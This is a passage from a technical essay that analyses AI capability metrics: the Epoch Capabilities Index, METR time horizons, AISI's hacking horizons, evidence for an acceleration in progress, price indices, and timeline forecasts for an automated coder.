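Suppose that a weaker model scores 27 percent on a benchmark and a stronger one 73 percent. The logistic function gives these values at −1 and 1, so

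α(C_weak − D) = −1 and α(C_strong − D) = 1.

With α = 1 and D = 0, the capabilities are −1 and 1. With α = 0.1 and D = 140, they are 130 and 150, but the predicted scores don't change. The data therefore can't determine the origin or the unit of the scale, so someone has to choose them.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI chose 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*), so one unit in the paper is about 24 points on the index. GPT-5's score is 66 percent higher than GPT-4's on the paper's scale and 19 percent higher on the index. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the ECI is at best an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero.

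A second benchmark extends the scale upwards. Suppose the models with ECIs of 130 and 150 score 12 and 27 percent on a harder test. The logistic function gives these scores at −2 and −1, so 20 points of capability correspond to one unit, which makes α 0.05 and the difficulty 170. A new model that scores 50 percent on this test gets an ECI of 170. But if the weaker of the two old models had scored 5 percent instead of 12, α would be 0.1, and the difficulty and the new model's ECI would both be 160. The new model's lead over the model at 150 would be 10 points instead of 20, even though its own score is the same.

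Real estimates use many more scores. The paper has 1,324, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current index. Epoch AI adjusts scores for random guessing and for known errors in the questions, takes each model's best result across settings, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

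A single score can't capture all the differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The method also treats each benchmark as a single item, so splitting one into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

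### The frontier since GPT-4

The table shows selected models that had the highest score when they were released. The values up to Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 |
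| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by convention |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 2026 | 174 | |

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier fit, with data up to December 2025, gave about 15. The index rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year, which is close to the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the pre-Astra trend.

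It is too early to call this another acceleration. Two strong models in a row are little evidence of a faster trend. Epoch AI also changed its method a week before that report, so scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

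The uncertainty grows when a model is close to the top of the available benchmarks, because the logistic curve flattens there. Its slope at a score p is α · p(1 − p), which is about five times smaller at 95 percent than at 50. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the effect with a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems. In that model, a score of 50 percent implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95 percent implies 176 ± 4. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and each addition changes what it measures.

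### How a straight line matches an exponential

METR's time horizons and the ECI come from nearly the same formula, although the horizons grow exponentially and the ECI grows linearly. In METR's curve, success depends on ln h − ln t, where h is the model's horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. So ln h has the same role as capability in the ECI, and ln t has the same role as difficulty. The different growth patterns need not mean that the two measures disagree about how fast AI is improving, because METR publishes h, the exponential of its ability estimate, while Epoch AI publishes the ability estimate itself.

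This similarity doesn't guarantee that the two measures agree, because they could have ranked or spaced the models differently. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. The typical single benchmark predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62. According to the formula, the horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.188, which is about 4.5 points on the public index. Growth of 14 to 15 points a year then corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 to 3.8 months, between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

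Extending the formula to GPT-6 Astra, whose ECI of 167 corresponds to a C of about 3.36, gives a horizon of 42 hours. That is close to the work week in second-hand reports about METR's newest suite. A single match is weak support for a formula fitted to models with far shorter horizons, but it gives no sign that the two measures have diverged. Future agreement will be harder to interpret because the index's 59 benchmarks now include METR's time horizons.

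### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI's case for an acceleration rests on 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. Its analysts fitted two straight lines that meet at a date t*:

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t*).

The last term is zero before t*, so growth is b points a year up to that date and b + c afterwards. Of 5,000 candidate dates for t*, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. Growth was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 percent acceleration in its summary.

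Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analysts compared the fits using AIC and BIC, criteria that penalise extra constants. Lower values are better.

| Fit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The difference in AIC corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the break. With only 17 points, statisticians usually add a correction that penalises extra constants more heavily, which reduces the odds to about 4 to 1. When the analysts randomly resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, two lines scored better 90 percent of the time on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC. This is moderate evidence for a break, but the size of the break is much less certain, with a 90 percent interval for the ratio of 1.3 to 3.1.

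The interval for the date of the acceleration runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, just after the interval ends. This mismatch may arise because the two lines have to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, a continuous line would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level.

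Ho and colleagues had identified the same month with a similar method, and they also tested how often that method raises a false alarm. When they simulated benchmark scores with a constant growth rate, the method still reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, and in up to 54 percent under some conditions. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a single line to a hyperbola, to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the models released before a given date, predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a better test of a trend than leaving out single results.

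A single straight line did clearly worse than accelerating curves for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of maths benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the test is better evidence for an acceleration than for any particular shape of it.

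The fourth measure was WeirdML, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Do the benchmarks produce the acceleration?

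Critics of the index argue that its equal steps come from the logistic function. Under that function, going from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95 percent. With the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar S-shape, the second gain would be a fifth smaller than the first. The scores on a single benchmark can't show which curve is right.

The critics accept that swapping one S-curve for another would change the chart only slightly. They are more concerned that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. One could then straighten or bend the ECI line by relabelling its values, as with any ordinal scale. The Bayesian update doesn't remove this problem, because a Bayesian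 model must also assume some link between capability and scores.

The critics also think that benchmarks and models develop together. Designers replace easy benchmarks with ones that discriminate more sharply between current frontier models. The critics calculate that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. That year also brought many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Changes in the tests could therefore be mistaken for changes in the models.

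Higher discrimination alone would not cause this, because the formula allows for it. A rise from 27 to 73 percent counts as 20 points on a benchmark with α = 0.1 but only 13 points if α = 0.15. The growth rate comes out too high only if the fit underestimates α for the newer benchmarks. It may do so, because the penalty on extreme values pulls the slopes down. Without the penalty, the critics find that newer benchmarks have about twice the discrimination of older ones. If the right ratio were 2 instead of 1.5 and nothing else changed, the acceleration would shrink from 1.85 to about 1.4. This estimate is rough, because slopes estimated without a penalty are noisier, but it suggests that higher discrimination explains part of the break more easily than all of it.

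The mix of subjects is a harder problem. If new benchmarks mostly test maths and coding, faster improvement in those subjects will make models' index scores rise faster, even if progress in other areas hasn't sped up. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them, and it warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated. The evidence for acceleration is therefore much stronger for checkable technical work than for AI capabilities in general.

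Epoch AI's other measures are less independent than they look. The maths index also combines an older, easier benchmark with newer, harder ones, and the critics estimate that the older one's discrimination is 30 to 40 percent lower than the others'. WeirdML is a single benchmark, and it shows no acceleration. Both the critics' explanation and Epoch AI's predict this result, and one year of early data is too little to decide between them.

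The critics see a similar join in METR's suite, between the single steps that take seconds and the longer HCAST tasks. Small gains in accuracy per step compound over a longer task, so the longer tasks may discriminate more sharply between models. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. They find that average scores on the suite start to rise faster at about 25 percent, roughly where the short tasks end. A difference in discrimination between short and long tasks would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon shrank when Barry changed its failures on short tasks to successes.

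The timing is a problem for this account. In Epoch AI's data, the language model Qwen2.5-72B has a horizon of 5.2 minutes and an average score of 36 percent. The first GPT-4 had almost the same horizon on the original suite, so it probably had a similar score and was already past the join in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that METR's horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. The join is unlikely to have caused an acceleration that came a year and a half after the best models had passed it, although it may well distort individual horizons.

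A better test would compare leading and lagging developers. If the scale is stretched above some ECI value, each developer's progress should seem to speed up when its models reach that value, regardless of the date. If better training caused the acceleration, developers who adopted it at about the same time should speed up together, even if their models had different ECI scores. The record-setting models can't distinguish between these explanations, because the non-reasoning records end at 132.3 and the reasoning records start at 136.4.

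Even a scale with equal steps would still measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which may be a poor guide to how useful they are. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, met the standard it sets for employees.

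## Comparing growth rates across tasks, thresholds and prices

Most of the evidence on how fast AI improves comes from software and mathematics. Researchers have also measured growth in office work, hacking and prices, and most of them report it as a doubling time or a yearly factor. Figures in the same unit aren't necessarily comparable, because each depends on the tasks, the success rate required, the period, and what the researchers held constant.

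### Time horizons outside software

In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng applied METR's method to benchmarks from other fields. According to METR, horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. It still describes the exponential trends in other domains as similar, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

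Two domains with the same doubling time form parallel lines on a logarithmic scale, so the gap between them amounts to a constant delay. The gap between software and computer use is a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Computer use would trail software by three to four years at METR's original doubling time of 212 days, or by about two years at 131 days. If the lines aren't parallel, the delay changes from year to year and a single number for it means little.

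Two teams can compare growth rates even if they average people's task times differently. According to METR, the arithmetic mean would be about 25 percent longer than the geometric mean it uses, which would raise every horizon by about a third of a doubling.

It matters much more whether the time a task takes humans predicts AI success at all. On METR's video tasks it is a poor predictor, possibly because the time depends mostly on the length of the video. Someone may have to watch an hour of film to answer an easy question about its last scene.

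When task length correlates only weakly with success, the success curve is nearly flat, and small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 50 to 55 percent on tasks at its current horizon. If the slope β is 0.6, a typical value for METR's software tasks, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.4, but if β is 0.1, it grows by a factor of 7.4.

The time a task takes people can also understate or overstate how hard it is for AI. In an earlier comparison by Epoch AI, people scored about 73 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40 percent. But AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

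### Ratings by thousands of workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied how AI models' success varies with task length across nearly all US occupations. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, keeping those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete it. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in at most 700 words.

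A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The same person also estimated how long the task would take, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours. The study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

The raters found 60 percent of the answers acceptable. The log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower for tasks ten times as long, which would reduce a 60 percent success rate to 53 percent. On METR's original data, the same calculation gives a drop of 1.08, which would reduce 60 percent to 34 percent. Mertens and colleagues call the flat pattern a "rising tide" because models improve on short and long tasks together. When the curve is steep, progress is more like a "crashing wave", because models go from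 mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a narrow range of task lengths.

Success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than most of METR's figures, but the flat curve accounts for the difference. If b is the slope per tenfold increase in length, doubling the length lowers the log-odds by 0.30 · b. If newer models raise the log-odds by g a year, then

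doubling time = 0.30 · b/g years.

On the O\*NET tasks, a doubling time of 2.7 months with b = 0.27 implies that g is about 0.36, so the odds of an acceptable answer grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. With METR's slope of 1.08, the same improvement would give a doubling time of 11 months. On METR's original suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 is 165 days, which implies that g is about 0.72. Measured in log-odds, models therefore improved about twice as fast on METR's tasks as on the O\*NET tasks, even though their doubling time was twice as long.

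Mertens and colleagues point out that an almost flat curve would give an extremely short doubling time even with virtually no progress, and they prefer to report the change in success rates. When they counted only answers rated 9, meaning better than an average worker's, progress looked faster by doubling time, which fell from 2.7 months to 1.6. It looked slower by failure rate, which took 3.2–4.5 years to halve instead of 2.2–2.8.

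The curve's flatness is uncertain because errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten it and shorten the doubling time in proportion. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. They consider that implausible, but smaller errors could explain part of the difference. METR's very short tasks explain little of it, since the slope on METR's data is still 0.99 without them.

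They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's software problems have definite solutions and many O\*NET tasks don't. The format probably matters too. The O\*NET tasks in computing and mathematics take people 20 hours on average, but their slope is 0.29, almost as flat as the average slope. A 20-hour job that fits into 150 words of instructions and a 700-word answer probably lacks much of what makes long projects hard.

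In about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare support, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A doubling time for those families would be close to meaningless, but researchers can still measure how often workers accept the answers.

### What changing the threshold does

On METR's curve, the 80 percent horizon is 2/β doublings below the 50 percent horizon. If β is the same for every model, this distance stays the same, so both horizons have the same doubling time. The same holds for any other pair of thresholds.

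If β changes, the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons grow at different rates. For example, if a new model doubles the 50 percent horizon in four months while β falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap between the two horizons widens from 3.3 doublings to 4. The 80 percent horizon then grows by only a third of a doubling in those four months. At that pace, it would take a year to double.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80 percent horizon did not keep up with its record 50 percent horizon. The fitted slopes in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that reanalyses METR's data, correspond to a β of 0.84 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The lower β widens the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons by one doubling, so Opus 4.5 needed twice the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to match that model's 80 percent horizon.

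These differences may come partly from the fitting. A curve with two constants can't fit high and low success rates separately, and METR warns that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks near its 20 percent horizon. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed, on 11 of 12 measures, Barry's finding that a common slope predicts left-out results better than separate slopes. With a common slope, the 80 percent horizons must double at the same rate as the 50 percent ones, so they aren't an independent check on the trend. The O\*NET data also support a common slope over time, since the slope was 0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those from 2025.

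A common slope makes the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same rate only if difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In METR's suite, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The 50 percent horizon crosses that range before the 80 percent horizon does, so the two should grow unusually fast at different times. Comparing them over a short period could then show a difference in growth that has nothing to do with reliability.

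Researchers cannot yet measure horizons at very high success thresholds. According to METR, measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

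### The UK's cyber series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes horizons for hacking. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that human experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and that experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI uses an 80 percent threshold and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write.

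In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50 and 80 percent reliability. The UK government publicised that figure with AISI's first report on AI trends. By February 2026, AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months means growth by a factor of 2.8 a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

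These two models are also at the limit of what the suite can measure. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. As with the newest models on METR's suite, there is therefore almost no upper bound on the estimates of their horizons. The earlier trend is steadier, with a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

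AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking is only slightly longer than METR's for software when both use the same threshold and nearly the same period. AISI refitted METR's 80 percent horizons for frontier models from o1-preview onwards and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The 4.2 months is within the range that AISI gets by leaving out one model. The difference looks much larger if AISI's 4.7 months is compared with METR's 50 percent figure for models since 2024, which is 89 days, or 2.9 months.

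Horizon levels also need adjusting before they can be compared across success thresholds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80 percent cyber horizon of 16 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon would be about an hour if the slope, β, were 1, and 2.7 hours if it were 0.6. The conversion can't be precise without the slope for the cyber suite.

The token limit makes even the adjusted comparison uncertain. In AISI's longer simulated attacks on computer networks, models use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks they would still improve with more. Newer models benefit the most from larger budgets, so growth would probably look faster if each model could use as many tokens as it needed. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Its doubling time therefore measures only how fast hacking ability grows on a fixed token budget.

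### A horizon relative to human reliability

The essay on METR's data also proposes replacing the fixed threshold with human performance. METR's fitted curve predicts that its human participants would succeed on 22 percent of 16-hour tasks and about 3 percent of month-long ones, so it seems odd to require a 50 percent success rate before calling an AI system human-level. The proposed horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one, with the model more reliable than those people on shorter tasks. For GPT-5, this horizon is about 4.5 hours, while its 50 percent horizon is 137 minutes and the people's is 98 minutes.

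This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, whereas the 50 percent horizon took 6.8 months over the same period. The formula for the crossing point explains most of the difference. If the model's curve has constants h and β and the human curve has H and γ, setting the odds equal gives

t = h · (h/H)^(γ/(β − γ)).

So the new horizon t grows as the 50 percent horizon h to the power β/(β − γ). With a γ of about 0.55 for METR's human curve and a β of 0.84 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the power is 2.9, so each doubling of h means almost three doublings of t. A doubling time of 6.8 months becomes 2.3 months without any change in slope, so the steeper line largely shows the same progress on a different measure.

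The formula breaks down as β − γ, the difference between the slopes, approaches zero. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 440 minutes on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5, whose β is only slightly above γ, had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. At that length, both curves predict a success rate of about 1 in 200,000, so the crossing point has no practical meaning. If β for Opus 4.5 were 0.65 instead of 0.58, its horizon would be about 11 weeks.

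The essay argues that this favours a hyperbola over an exponential. A statistical comparison before the Opus 4.5 result gave the hyperbola 99 percent of the weight. But it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the essay says the result is sensitive to which models are included. The theoretical argument, that models' slopes are gradually approaching the human slope, rests on a noisy trend with an R² of about 0.3.

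The human curve is a bigger weakness, because METR considers its participants poorly motivated to finish the long tasks and says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. In the essay's test, raising the assumed human success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22 to 50 percent cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. Better human data could therefore reverse the order of the two models, so this measure is a poor basis for a growth rate until someone collects that data. The objection to fixed thresholds still holds, because a 50 percent horizon of a month would not show whether a model is better or worse than people at month-long tasks.

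### Falling prices and rising bills

Estimates of how fast AI prices change differ even more than estimates of doubling times, because researchers hold different things constant. They differ even though prices are in dollars for every model and don't depend on how long people take to do a task.

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that could match leading models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would last.

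*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines the cost of running a benchmark, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token. For a given level of performance, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices for the whole market, of the kind that statistical agencies use to adjust for inflation. A matched-model index follows the price of each model over time. If a better model comes out at the old price, this index doesn't change, although buyers get more for their money. A hedonic index instead fits

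ln(price) = constant + β · capability + δ,

where δ has a separate value for each month and β here is the price of capability. The change in δ shows how prices moved for models of equal capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model price index fell by 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Both declines are much smaller than those in the other studies, which track the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, whereas Zhu's indices average prices across everything on sale.

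| Held constant | Price of | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on science questions | A token | Falls 40-fold | Epoch AI |
| Benchmark performance | Running the benchmark | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Being at the frontier | Running the model | Rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The individual model | A token | Falls 7% | Zhu |
| Capability, whole market | A token | Falls 40% | Zhu |
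| Capability, from April 2025 | A completed task | Rises 36% | Zhu |
| Capability, from September 2025 | A completed task | Rises 120% | Zhu |
| Capability, from March 2026 | A completed task | Falls 38% | Zhu |

The last three rows end in July 2026 but use different starting dates and versions of the method. They disagree on whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling, and all three intervals include zero. The first version of the paper reported that this price had stopped falling, but Zhu later withdrew the claim. The main problem is that the data source measured each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. Zhu cites a 2026 Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate is based on the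 cheapest way to reach each level, and Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models involved, so they can't confirm or refute it.

Even the per-token index's yearly decline depends on the period measured. The first version included August 2026, when the price data came from a different source, which raised the yearly decline from 40 to 52 percent. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers the 40 percent figure to 35 percent. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total decline, and the index didn't fall in the last seven months.

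A growth rate that depends on distances along a capability scale can also change a great deal even if the ranking of models stays almost the same. Zhu estimates capability from benchmark scores, much as Epoch AI does for its index. Zhu then removed six benchmarks whose results looked suspicious, possibly because models had seen the questions in training. The ranking hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the distances between models did. With two ways of handling measurement error, the decline became slower by 0.40 and 0.51 in logarithms, which was most of the original decline in each case. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the reduction was only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

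### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two growth rates are comparable only if they describe the same kind of change. The price of a fixed level of performance and the price of frontier performance can move in opposite directions, so neither can be used in place of the other. To compare time horizons across two domains, the time humans need for a task has to predict AI success in both, and about equally strongly. If the slope relating success to task length differs between the domains, the yearly change in the odds of success at a few fixed task lengths is a better measure than the doubling time.

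The threshold should also be the same, unless the data support a common slope and an even rise in difficulty. The period, the models and the budget for each attempt should match too. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to run the same models on both sets of tasks. This also has a statistical advantage, because a model that does unusually well on one set often does so on the other. METR notes that such correlations make comparisons between models somewhat more precise than one would infer from the separate error bars. A comparison of two growth rates should gain precision in the same way if the analyst estimates their ratio directly, by resampling the models and refitting both lines each time.

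AISI's comparison with METR is the closest to like-for-like. It uses the same threshold and a similar period, but the selection of models differs slightly, and AISI set a token limit for its own tests. The comparison supports the claim that time horizons in both hacking and software have been doubling every four to five months since late 2024. The difference between doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to show which is growing faster.

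## From a fitted trend to a dated forecast

Turning a doubling time into a date takes one more step. If the time horizon is now h and doubles every d days, it reaches a target H after

d · log₂(H/h) days.

The usual target is one month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours. A calendar month has about 730 hours, which is 2.1 doublings more, so two forecasts of a "one-month horizon" can differ by nine months just because one uses working hours and the other uses calendar hours.

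Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A month of work is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month under each of METR's three doubling times, which come from models released since 2024, 2023 and 2019. It also gives dates for two other starting points.

| Starting point | 89 days | 131 days | 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours in February 2026 (official figure for Opus 4.6) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
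| 5 hours 20 minutes in February 2026 (private tasks only, corrected for noise) | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 (second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra) | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 |

The last row has the narrowest range because only 2.1 doublings remain, but it combines a figure from METR's newest suite with doubling times from the old one. All nine dates are before 2030, when METR expected a one-month horizon based on its original long-run trend.

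The longest task in Time Horizon 1.1, the suite on which METR measured the trend, takes a person about 30 hours. Going from 12 hours to a month requires 3.8 doublings, and the last 2.5 are beyond the length of that task. The newest suite includes longer tasks, but the human times for most of them are estimates.

### The horizon an automated coder would need

A one-month horizon is a round number, and nothing special happens when a model reaches it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead asks when AI will be able to replace programmers. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its authors say they had mostly finished the scenario before METR published its graph, so their original dates didn't come from it. But METR's horizons became central to the group's later forecasting model.

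The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when that will happen, the forecasters have to decide what horizon such a system would need. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had been an 80 percent horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

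Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of roughly 1.2 hours. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 10.7 doublings from there. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a year of work after 43 months, in September 2029. That is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, so the doubling time would have to shorten to meet his date.

### Shrinking doublings and infinite horizons

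The main argument for expecting a speed-up is that a system able to do any task a person can do would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it starts to fail. An exponential is finite at every date, so if such a system arrives, the curve has to bend upwards before then. METR calls this a good argument.

The argument depends on what counts as failure, though. A system exactly as reliable as METR's human participants, whose own 50 percent horizon was about an hour and a half, would have a finite horizon, and so would one that made an uncorrected mistake once in every million steps. The argument holds for a system that can always notice and repair its mistakes, but it doesn't establish when the bend should begin.

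Forecasters often model the bend by making each doubling a fixed percentage shorter than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to

4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The first n doublings take 40 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The next table uses the same formula with other rates of shrinkage, starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

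| Each doubling is shorter by | One month at 50 percent | One year at 80 percent | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 months | 43 months | Never |
| 5% | 14 months | 34 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 12 months | 22 months | 27 months |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the one-year horizon arrives in May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median, although the group's model is more complicated. Requiring a three-year horizon instead would delay the date by only 2 months, compared with about 6 months if the doubling time were constant.

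The rate at which doubling times shrink has a large effect on distant dates but almost none on near ones. When the 10 percent curve reaches a one-month horizon, the curve with a constant doubling time is only half a doubling behind, a factor of 1.4, and METR's measurements are too uncertain to detect that difference. METR raised the same problem with the AI Futures model, in which changing one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on how super-exponential growth will be, so the predicted date depends largely on the forecaster's judgment about this parameter.

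Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. They subtract 1 so that zero means no speedup. A rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 is then one doubling, and so is a rise from 2 to 3.

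This is closer to what the forecast is about, because the Automated Coder is defined by its usefulness to a company. But uplift is hard to measure, and the forecasters still have to choose the level of uplift at which human engineers are no longer worth their salaries.

### If compute grows more slowly

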